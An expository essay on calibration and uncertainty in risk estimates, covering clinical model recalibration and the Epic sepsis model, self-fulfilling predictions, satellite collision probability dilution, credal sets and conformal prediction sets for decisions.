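Calibration at one hospital is weak evidence of calibration at another. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a model to predict which patients with thyroid cancer would stop responding to radioactive iodine, a standard treatment. They trained it on 212 patients at a hospital in Nanjing, then tested it on 90 others from the same hospital and 122 from a second hospital.

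| | Same hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| Average estimate | 7.3% | 24.1% |
| Observed rate | 15.6% | 14.8% |
| Calibration slope | 0.366 | 0.304 |

The model ranked patients equally well at both hospitals, but its average estimate was half the observed rate at the first and well above it at the second. A correction fitted at the first hospital would have raised the estimates and worsened the error at the second.

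The two errors probably have different causes. The underestimate at the first hospital can't be due to a change of hospital, and is more likely due to overfitting, because the training data included only 32 patients with the event. The model gave 61 of the 90 test patients there an estimate of practically zero, and two of those 61 had the event. One of the mutations that raise the model's estimates was about ten times as common at the second hospital (23.8%) as among the first hospital's test patients (2.2%). The estimates rose accordingly, but the event rate didn't. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 14 events in one test and 18 in the other, but the slopes are far enough below 1 to rule out using the raw estimates.

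Base rates alone can't correct a model for a new hospital, because the correction also assumes that patients with the disease look the same at both places, and so do patients without it. Suppose 30% of patients had the disease where the model was developed and 10% have it at the new hospital. Under that assumption, the model's odds should be multiplied by (0.1/0.9)/(0.3/0.7), or 0.26, so an estimate of 50% becomes 21%.

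But that assumption often fails. Van Calster and colleagues describe a coronary artery disease model developed on data in which 31% of patients had the disease, compared with 44% in Innsbruck. The formula would have raised the estimates for Innsbruck, which were already too high. Hospitals also differ in how they measure things, which patients other doctors refer to them and how they treat those patients. A hospital therefore needs its own outcome data to know even whether the estimates are too high or too low.

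With those data, recalibration is often easy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and external validation of an admission-based model for in-hospital mortality*, tested a model for patients with severe flare-ups of chronic lung disease on 1,431 patients at another hospital. The calibration slope was 0.883, slightly below the ideal of 1. Adjusting the intercept and slope brought the calibration close to ideal, left the AUC at 0.817 and barely changed the Brier score, which fell from 0.0250 to 0.0248. However, the researchers seem to have checked the correction on the same patients they used to fit it, which would guarantee a good intercept and slope.

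Recalibration can also correct a model's average estimate without correcting the spread of its estimates. *Reply to 'Interpreting the clinical utility and generalizability'* (2026) concerns a model that predicts complications of surgery. After recalibration, its average estimates were almost exactly right at outside hospitals for every outcome. The calibration slopes, which reflect the spread and should be 1, were close to 1 for death in hospital but as low as 0.477 for some other outcomes, including kidney injury. A hospital that checked only the averages would have missed the low slopes.

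How much a hospital should adjust a risk model depends on how much data it has. Van Calster and colleagues suggest starting with the intercept, which corrects the overall level of predicted risk, and re-estimating the whole model only if there is data on many patients.

A correction also goes out of date. In *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues (2026) write that heart surgery has become safer, so models based on older operations tend to overestimate risk for today's low-risk patients. EuroSCORE II, a widely used score of this kind, also substantially underestimates deaths after emergency surgery for a torn aorta. Lowering all its estimates to suit low-risk patients would make that underestimate worse.

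### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known medical model that performed worse than expected in new hospitals is a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold, the model flagged a third of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

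Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise.

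Later studies supported the researchers' doubts. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined three studies with more than 900,000 patient records and found an average AUC of 0.65. Results for individual hospitals ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems that had all done so. The model scores patients from 0 to 100, and the researchers found the cutoff score for each system that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

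| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, whose AUCs in the same study were between 0.65 and 0.84. But hospitals still can't copy each other's cut-offs. With Emory's cut-off of 37, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Doctors also shouldn't read the score as a percentage chance of sepsis. Every flagged patient at Emory scored at least 37, but only 25% of them had sepsis.

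Whether such alerts are worthwhile depends on how the harm of missing sepsis compares with the burden of false alarms. In Michigan, doctors would check about 6.7 patients without sepsis for each one with it. This could be worthwhile if the check is quick, since sepsis is often fatal. But the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. If every score above the cut-off raised an alert, staff would get 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came within the 12 hours before sepsis. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts, though this doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

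The figures also leave out some of the hardest cases. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan.

By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

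A model that is already in use can also affect the records used to test it. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, which can cause a doubtful case to be recorded as sepsis and make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small here. In other settings, a prediction can change the outcome itself.

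### How a harmful model can look accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the side effects are serious, the hospital decides to reserve the treatment for patients who are likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them, even though fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

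Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, with the following survival rates.

| Tumour | Everyone treated | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% (treated, with no effect) |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% (no longer treated) |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths, but the model's AUC goes up. With only two possible estimates, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who have slow-growing tumours and the share of all deaths that occur among patients with fast-growing ones. Both shares are 60% before the change, which gives an AUC of 0.60, and they are 75% and 67% afterwards, which gives 0.71. The hospital has made the prediction come true more often by withholding treatment from patients with a poor outlook.

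A calibration test would detect a change in this case, because the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. The usual response would be to recalibrate the model so that it correctly predicts 20%. The recalibrated model would have perfect calibration and a better AUC, but using it would still keep treatment from the patients who needed it.

Conversely, a good model's AUC can fall after doctors start using it. Suppose 30% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients have a heart attack without a certain drug, which halves the risk. If doctors give the drug to the patients the model identifies as high-risk, that group's rate falls to 15%. With 100 patients in each group, the drug prevents 15 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. A hospital that judged the model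 by its AUC might withdraw it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in each situation.

| Policy with the model | Policy before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everybody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treat nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
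| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treat everybody | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table applies when the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the old policy treated all patients alike, and the mix of patients hasn't changed. Real models rarely meet these conditions, so a hospital shouldn't use the table as a test. It is more useful as a warning that the same change in AUC can be a good or a bad sign. In the simulations, some harmful models had a rising AUC even when the treatment effects were not extreme.

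### Calibrated before and after

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if using it does not change the outcome it predicts. The proof uses the same simple setting, in which the feature x has two values.

1. Write μ₀(x) for the event rate among patients with feature x before deployment, and μ₁(x) for the rate afterwards.
2. The model leads to different treatment for the two groups, so it must give them different estimates. Each estimate therefore belongs to only one group.
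3. Calibration before deployment means that the estimate for each group equals μ₀(x). Calibration afterwards means that the same estimate equals μ₁(x). So μ₀(x) = μ₁(x).
4. The change in a group's event rate is the change in the share of its patients who receive treatment, multiplied by the effect of treatment on them. If the product is zero, then either the treatment stayed the same or it has no effect on that group.

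In the heart attack example, the 30% estimate was accurate until doctors started using the model, then became too high because the drug worked. If 30% of those patients had still had heart attacks, the drug would not have helped them.

When a model uses more features, patients with the same estimate can differ, and a treatment's effects on their risk can cancel out. If a treatment lowers the risk from 30% to 20% for half of these patients and raises it to 40% for the other half, the 30% estimate stays calibrated even though the treatment harms half of them.

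Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model with this property is not useful for treatment decisions. That goes a little too far, because their proof concerns only the predicted outcome. If the hospital had stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with slow-growing tumours, their survival would have stayed at 60% and they would have avoided the side effects. The patients would have been better off, and the model would have been calibrated both before and after the change.

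The result means that an estimate has to specify the treatment it assumes, not that doctors should want miscalibrated estimates. The turbine estimate likewise has to mean the risk if the machine keeps running. An estimate of "a 30% risk without the drug" can remain true after every high-risk patient starts taking the drug, but the hospital can no longer check it by counting heart attacks.

### Monitoring, trials and causal estimates

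Many hospitals and regulators plan to monitor models for drops in accuracy and update them in response. In the heart attack example, this would undo the benefit. An updated model would estimate the high-risk patients' risk at 15%. If doctors prescribe the drug only when the estimated risk is 20% or more, they would stop prescribing it to these patients, and the risk would go back up to 30%.

A hospital should therefore also record which treatments patients receive and how they fare. If the AUC falls while more high-risk patients receive the drug and fewer have heart attacks, the model may be working. This is weak evidence, since another new treatment or a change in the patients might have made heart attacks rarer anyway.

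Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best test. The hospital gives the model to randomly chosen doctors, then compares their patients' average outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. Other changes over time affect both groups, so they don't distort the comparison. Randomising doctors instead of patients makes sense because a doctor who has seen the model's estimates for some patients may treat the others differently too.

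A trial to test whether a risk model saves lives needs many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 8%, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 3,200 in each arm. If it randomised doctors instead, with each treating 100 patients, a correlation of just 0.01 between the outcomes of one doctor's patients would raise that to about 6,400. A small hospital can't run such a trial alone. The 2026 study of the sepsis model was large, but it compared scores with diagnoses and was not designed to test whether the model saves lives.

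Another approach is to build a model that estimates each patient's risk with and without treatment. For the patients with cancer, it would estimate survival rates of 60% with or without treatment for slow-growing tumours, and 40% with treatment and 20% without it for fast-growing ones. The hospital could then see that treatment helps only the patients with fast-growing tumours. The difference between the two estimates is called the conditional average treatment effect.

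These estimates need stronger evidence than ordinary predictions, because no patient is observed both with and without treatment. The hospital in the example had treated everyone, so its records contained no information about survival without radiotherapy. It would have needed either a trial or data from a hospital that treated only some patients, and in the second case it would also have needed good reason to think the two groups were otherwise alike.

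### What studies report and what the rules require

Many studies of medical risk models don't report whether the estimated risks matched how often the outcomes occurred. Van Calster and colleagues cite several systematic reviews that found researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination. More recent reviews of individual fields suggest this hasn't changed much.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, found seven models that predict how patients on dialysis will fare after an infection of the abdominal lining. Four came with no information about calibration, two with only a plot, and one with only a Hosmer–Lemeshow test. The reviewers asked the researchers behind all seven models for the calibration slope and intercept, which none had reported. Five replied, but none could supply them. None of the seven studies had tested whether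 using the model helped patients.

For heart surgery, Magouliotis and colleagues likewise found that studies of machine learning models seldom report calibration, net benefit or tests on new patients. They describe one exception, a comparison on more than 220,000 patients in which machine learning had an AUC of about 0.83, versus 0.82 for EuroSCORE II, but was no better calibrated. Seven small models and a selective review of one specialty can't show how common these problems are across medicine, but they are consistent with the earlier, broader reviews.

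Reporting guidelines recommend more than this. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models, researchers should state how they measured performance, including calibration and clinical usefulness. Hoessly notes that recent guidelines in the TRIPOD family recommend or at least mention net benefit. A study can follow a checklist even if its model is poor, but the reporting can make the model's faults visible. Tan and colleagues followed an earlier TRIPOD guideline and stated that hospitals would have to recalibrate the thyroid model before using its probabilities.

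Regulators have paid more attention to monitoring. The US Food and Drug Administration published principles for machine learning in medical devices in 2021 and for planned updates to such devices in 2023, and both sets call for monitoring after release. The European Medicines Agency has made a similar recommendation for AI used in developing and monitoring medicines. Van Amsterdam and colleagues object that all three documents focus on predictive performance, and that monitoring this wouldn't protect patients in the radiotherapy example.

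The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to be appropriately accurate throughout their use. Developers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions, and monitor the system once it is on the market. The Act doesn't prescribe a metric, so a developer could arguably state an AUC and leave out calibration. A hospital that plans to compare a system's risk estimates with a treatment threshold should also ask for the calibration slope and intercept, and check both on its own patients.

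## When one probability is not enough

Suppose a type of turbine has two warning lights. Engineers have opened 10,000 turbines after the old light came on and found a cracked blade in 5,000 of them. The other light is new, and nobody has yet opened a turbine after it came on. An operator might put the chance of a cracked blade at 50% for both lights, based on the inspections for the old light and on having no reason to favour either answer for the new one. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a probability its weight, and the estimate for the old light has much more weight than the estimate for the new one.

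### Ellsberg's choices

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a similar pair of bets. A known urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. An unknown urn contains 100 balls, each red or black, in an undisclosed mix. A player names a colour and wins a prize if the next ball drawn has that colour. Many people would rather bet on the known urn than the unknown one, both when the colour is red and when it is black.

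No single probability explains both preferences. Preferring the known urn for red implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, and preferring the known urn for black implies the same about black. But the two chances must add up to 100%.

Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probabilities, usually reply that these people are mistaken, because one number is enough for a single choice. Suppose an operator thinks that a new turbine design fails in either 1% or 13% of weeks and considers the two rates equally likely. The overall probability of failure is then 7%. With the usual losses, running the turbine has an expected loss of 1.33 and stopping it 0.93, the same as for an old design known to fail in 7% of weeks. Simeone derives the general result that a decision maker who wants the best average outcome needs only the overall probability, provided the model and the starting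 probabilities are right.

The range of possible failure rates matters when the operator can gather evidence. A test that revealed the new design's true rate would cut the average loss from 0.93 to 0.53, while the same test on the old design would not reduce the loss. The range also matters to anyone with a large fleet. Of 1,000 turbines of the old design, between 50 and 90 would almost certainly fail in a week, whereas of 1,000 of the new design, either about 10 or about 130 would fail.

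### Satellite collision warnings

Suppose tracking data predict that two satellites will pass 200 m apart, and that they will collide if their centres come within 10 m of each other. The satellites pass so fast that operators need to consider only the plane at right angles to their relative motion. If the prediction has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ in each direction, the probability of a collision is approximately

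P ≈ (R²/2σ²) × exp(−d²/2σ²)

where R is the combined radius and d is the predicted miss distance. The formula multiplies the probability density at the point of a direct hit by the area of a circle with radius R.

| Position uncertainty σ | Probability of collision | Action at a threshold of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.000007 | None |
| 141 m | 0.0009 | Manoeuvre |
| 1,000 m | 0.00005 | None |

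The operator takes no action with either the best or the worst tracking data. At σ = 50 m, a collision would require an error of about four standard deviations. At σ = 1,000 m, the satellites could pass almost anywhere within several square kilometres, so very little of the probability falls within any particular circle with a radius of 10 m. Engineers call this second effect probability dilution. *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024) places the peak collision probability at σ = d/√2, which is 141 m here.

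### False confidence

In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) argue that this makes the probability a misleading measure of risk. The satellites' paths are fixed, and only the estimates of them vary. A collision would be unlikely if the paths themselves varied at random by 1,000 m, but if the satellites are on a collision course, recalculating the probability with worse data does not make them safer.

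The problem is easiest to see when the satellites are heading for a direct hit. At σ = 1,000 m, the formula cannot give more than R²/2σ², or 0.00005, even if the predicted miss distance is zero. No tracking result could lead the operator to act. More generally, the operator acts when exp(−d²/2σ²) is greater than 2Tσ²/R², where T is the threshold. If a direct hit is coming, random errors make exp(−d²/2σ²) equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The rule therefore detects a share

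1 − 2Tσ²/R²

of direct hits, or none if this is negative. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, use this formula to assess real missions. In the example, the share is 99.5% at σ = 50 m, 96% at 141 m and zero at 1,000 m.

Balch and colleagues' false confidence theorem proves that the problem extends beyond satellites to any method that spreads probability smoothly over the possible values of an unknown quantity. If a region around the true value is small enough, it receives almost no probability, so the method will almost always give a high probability to the false statement that the value lies outside it. This causes harm only when someone cares about such a small region, as satellite operators do. Williams (2018) finds that the more extreme cases mainly involve non-linear functions of several unknowns, such as a distance calculated from two coordinates.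 Errors in the coordinates tend to make the predicted distance too large.

They propose manoeuvring whenever the data are compatible with a collision. In the plane of the example, a circle with a radius of 3σ around the predicted position has a 98.9% chance of containing the true position. If the operator manoeuvres whenever that circle comes within 10 m of a direct hit, they will fail to act on at most 1.1% of collisions. Under this rule, the operator would manoeuvre at σ = 141 m and 1,000 m, but not at 50 m.

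Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, favour a closely related test. It calculates how often the prediction would be at least this far off if a collision were coming. For a direct hit, this probability, called a p-value, is exp(−d²/2σ²), which is the collision formula without the factor that causes dilution. The p-values in the example are 0.0003, 0.37 and 0.98. An operator who dismisses a warning only when the p-value is below 1% will miss 1% of direct hits, however poor the tracking. A p-value of 0.98 means only that the data give no reason to rule out a collision, not that one is 98% likely.

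In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) simulated satellites that were just close enough to touch. As the noise increased, the Bayesian calculation gave more and more confidence in a miss. Their own method, which treats the true distance as fixed and the data as random, wrongly gave more than 95% confidence in a miss only 5% of the time.

### The Bayesian defence

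The Bayesian defence starts from how rare collisions are. Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, compare the situation to two cars parked somewhere in a large car park. With no other information, the cars are probably not side by side. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the critics' side, but several commenters disagree. One points out that an operator whose sensor fails during an apparent collision course would still have the earlier, better data, and so would not feel safer because of the noise. Another compares the theorem to drawing a small circle around a bullet hole, since before the shot anyone would have been right to bet that the bullet would land outside the circle.

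Balch and colleagues want to know what share of the satellites that are going to collide will get a warning, whereas a Bayesian wants to know what share of the satellites with a given estimate will collide. Suppose a million pairs have a calibrated estimate of 0.00005. Then 50 pairs will collide, and an operator who manoeuvres only when the estimate exceeds 1 in 10,000 will prevent none of those collisions. But preventing them would take a million manoeuvres, or 20,000 for each collision, and the operator decided that this was too many by choosing that threshold.

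It is harder to establish whether the estimates are calibrated. Morris and colleagues show that the formula follows from Bayes' rule only if every possible miss distance and direction was equally likely before the tracking began, with equal probability for equal areas. This assumption is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but nobody knows whether close approaches follow this pattern. Collisions are too rare to check calibration directly, since Carpenter and colleagues count only one that operators failed to prevent, between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 in 2009. Morris and colleagues compared the combined probabilities for two satellites with a model based on the density of debris. They roughly agreed for one satellite, but for the other the combined probability was much higher than the model's.

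Even with a calibrated collision probability of 0.00005, the operator needs σ to decide whether to request more tracking. At σ = 50 m, more tracking is unlikely to change the decision. At σ = 1,000 m, it could show that the satellites will miss by a kilometre or that they are about to collide.

### What operators do

NASA's collision-avoidance team assumes a miss unless the probability of collision exceeds 1 in 10,000, and recommends treating diluted probabilities like any others. Hejduk and Snow defend this partly by arguing that operators already accept most of the risk, since they estimate that about 92% of the objects that could destroy a satellite in low orbit are too small to track. This is a fair argument against very expensive precautions, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risks that operators can avoid.

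The stronger argument against these rules is that operators would have to act on many more events. For satellites at 600 to 800 km, Hejduk and Snow counted about one event per satellite per year that was above the usual threshold half a day before the closest approach. The 3σ rule would have flagged 75. Morris and colleagues cite a preliminary estimate that a p-value rule with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would require about eight times as many manoeuvres as now. These figures are hard to reconcile because the two rules are so similar, but either increase would be too much for many operators.

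The current rule also misses more direct hits than one would expect from its threshold. Morris and colleagues estimate that, when the decision is made one day ahead, the rule would detect 71% of direct hits for NASA's Terra satellite, 70% for NOAA 20 and 39% for the Fermi space telescope. These figures are averages over the tracking quality in each satellite's records from 2021 to 2024. A p-value threshold of 10% would detect 90% of direct hits for all three.

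Some operators take a middle course. Satcat, a software service, replaces a diluted probability with the highest one that any σ could produce for the same predicted miss. In the example, 0.00005 becomes 0.0009, which is above the threshold. Going by Hejduk and Snow's figures, this would roughly double the number of serious events at 600 to 800 km, an increase they consider manageable. Operators also wait as long as they safely can before acting, because new tracking data usually reduce σ and rule out a collision.

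Another option is to use a much lower threshold. SpaceX told the US communications regulator that its satellites manoeuvre at a probability about 100 times lower than the industry standard. If the standard is 1 in 10,000, that is roughly 1 in a million, and the rule would detect 98% of direct hits in the example even at σ = 1,000 m. However, satellites would have to manoeuvre very often. *Space.com* reports in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* that the company's satellites made more than 355,000 manoeuvres in a year.

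### Credal sets and worst-case rules

A system can also report its uncertainty about the probability itself. It can do this with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that are all compatible with the evidence. For a yes-or-no event, a credal set is usually a range of probabilities. Suppose an operator has records of 200 turbines with the same readings, and 8 of them (4%) failed.

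1. The operator works out a margin r around the observed 4%. Simeone gives a formula that makes the range contain the true probability at least 95% of the time, r = √((k ln 2 + ln 20)/2n), where k is the number of outcomes and n the number of records. Here r is 10.5 percentage points, so the range runs from 0% to 14.5%.
2. For each action, the operator finds the probability in that range that gives the highest expected loss. For running, it is 14.5%, with a loss of 2.75. For stopping, it is 0%, with a loss of 1.
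3. The operator chooses the action with the lower of these two losses and stops the turbine.

The operator can therefore plan for an expected loss of no more than 1, unless the data were unusually misleading, which happens at most 5% of the time. An operator who treated the 4% estimate as exact would run the turbine and expect to lose 0.76. Simeone shows that such a direct estimate is too optimistic about half the time, even with many records.

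The worst-case rule can be too cautious. If the true failure rate is 4%, stopping the turbine loses 0.96 on average, while running it loses only 0.76. With this formula, the operator would need about 18,000 records at the same failure rate before the rule allowed the turbine to run. With a standard 95% confidence interval, which is narrower, the operator would still need about 1,200.

When an action has several possible outcomes, their probability ranges also constrain each other. Badings and colleagues give an example in which an action leads to one state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to another with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the first can't be below 0.6, and a worst-case planner uses 0.6 instead of 0.5.

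A credal set explains Ellsberg's choices. If the share of red balls in the unknown urn could be anything from 0% to 100%, a bet on either colour is certain to lose in the worst case, while the known urn offers a 50% chance of winning. But someone who always chose by the worst case would also prefer a known urn with one red ball in 100 to the unknown urn, which seems far too cautious. Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour avoids this problem, because it gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the unknown urn contains. Simeone notes that such randomisation can improve worst-case decisions but makes behaviour less consistent, and few operators would want to decide at random whether to stop a turbine.

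### Prediction sets and the conformal method

A prediction set is a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a stated probability. The conformal method builds such sets from any model's estimates, even bad ones. Suppose a model gives probabilities for three conditions that could explain a turbine's readings: a sound machine, a loose sensor mount and a cracked blade. The operator wants a set that contains the true condition 80% of the time.

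1. Engineers choose nine past turbines that played no part in training the model and whose true condition they know.
2. For each turbine, they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true condition. In order, the scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85.
3. They multiply the number of turbines plus one by 80%, which gives 8, and take the eighth score, 0.60.
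4. For a new turbine, they include every condition with a score of at most 0.60, meaning a probability of at least 40%.

If the model gives the new turbine a 50% probability of being healthy, 42% of having a loose mount and 8% of having a cracked blade, the set contains "healthy" and "loose mount". With probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3%, it would contain only "healthy".

The method works because the new turbine comes from the same population as the nine others. Its score is therefore equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has an 80% probability of being among the lowest eight. The model's estimates don't need to be calibrated. Poor estimates lead to high scores and large sets, but the sets still contain the true condition 80% of the time.

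### Guaranteeing a level of loss

An operator who plans for the worst case within the set above would let the turbine run, because the set excludes a cracked blade and running without one incurs no loss. If the model's probabilities are right, this is the wrong choice on average. With an 8% chance of a cracked blade, running has an expected loss of 1.52, compared with 0.92 for stopping.

Prediction sets instead suit decision makers who want a result they can count on with a stated probability, such as 90%, and who choose the action with the best such guarantee. In the example, running the turbine has a 92% probability of no loss, so it has the best 90% guarantee. At 95%, running can guarantee only that the loss will be at most 19, while stopping guarantees a loss of at most 1, so the operator should stop the turbine.

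Simeone proves that someone with this goal loses nothing by receiving a well-chosen prediction set instead of the full probabilities. The set contains every state in which the action with the best guarantee does at least as well as guaranteed. By definition, these states have a total probability of at least 90%, so they form a valid prediction set. Within the set, that action's worst result is at least as good as the guarantee. No other action can have a better worst result there, because it would then have a better guarantee.

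The set must be well chosen. A set containing all three conditions also includes the true one at least 90% of the time, but it would make the operator stop the turbine for no benefit under this goal. Whoever builds the set therefore needs to know the losses. The proof also assumes that the probabilities given the observation are known, which is rarely true. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, a 2025 paper by Kiyani, Pappas, Roth and Hassani that Simeone draws on, obtains similar results when the guarantee holds on average over observations. The conformal method can provide that kind of guarantee from data alone.

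A guarantee of this kind limits how often bad outcomes occur, but not how bad they are. With a 90% guarantee, the operator would make the same choice whether a missed crack caused a loss of 19 or 19,000. Simeone suggests also looking at the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. That average is 15.2 for running the turbine and 1 for stopping it, so an operator who used this measure would stop the turbine.

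### Wide sets and average guarantees

Prediction sets can be too wide to guide a decision. With nine past turbines, none of their scores is high enough to serve as the cutoff for a 95% guarantee, so the set must include all three conditions. The engineers would need at least 19 past turbines before the set could exclude any condition.

More data doesn't always help. Suppose one turbine has a 10% risk of failure and another 40%. For each turbine, any set that contains the true outcome with a probability of 95% must include both "fails" and "keeps working". Because the two sets are identical, an operator who plans for the worst case will stop both turbines. Stopping both is right when a needless stop costs 1. When it costs 4, the risk threshold for stopping rises to 17.4% and the turbine at 10% should run, but the operator can't tell this from the set.

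The usual conformal guarantee is also an average over cases. Suppose the sets contain the true condition for 855 of 900 inland turbines and 45 of 100 coastal ones. They are right for 90% of turbines overall, as promised, but for only 45% of those on the coast. Engineers can correct this by calculating a separate cut-off from past coastal turbines, if they have enough of them. But as with multicalibration, this protects only the groups that someone has thought to check.
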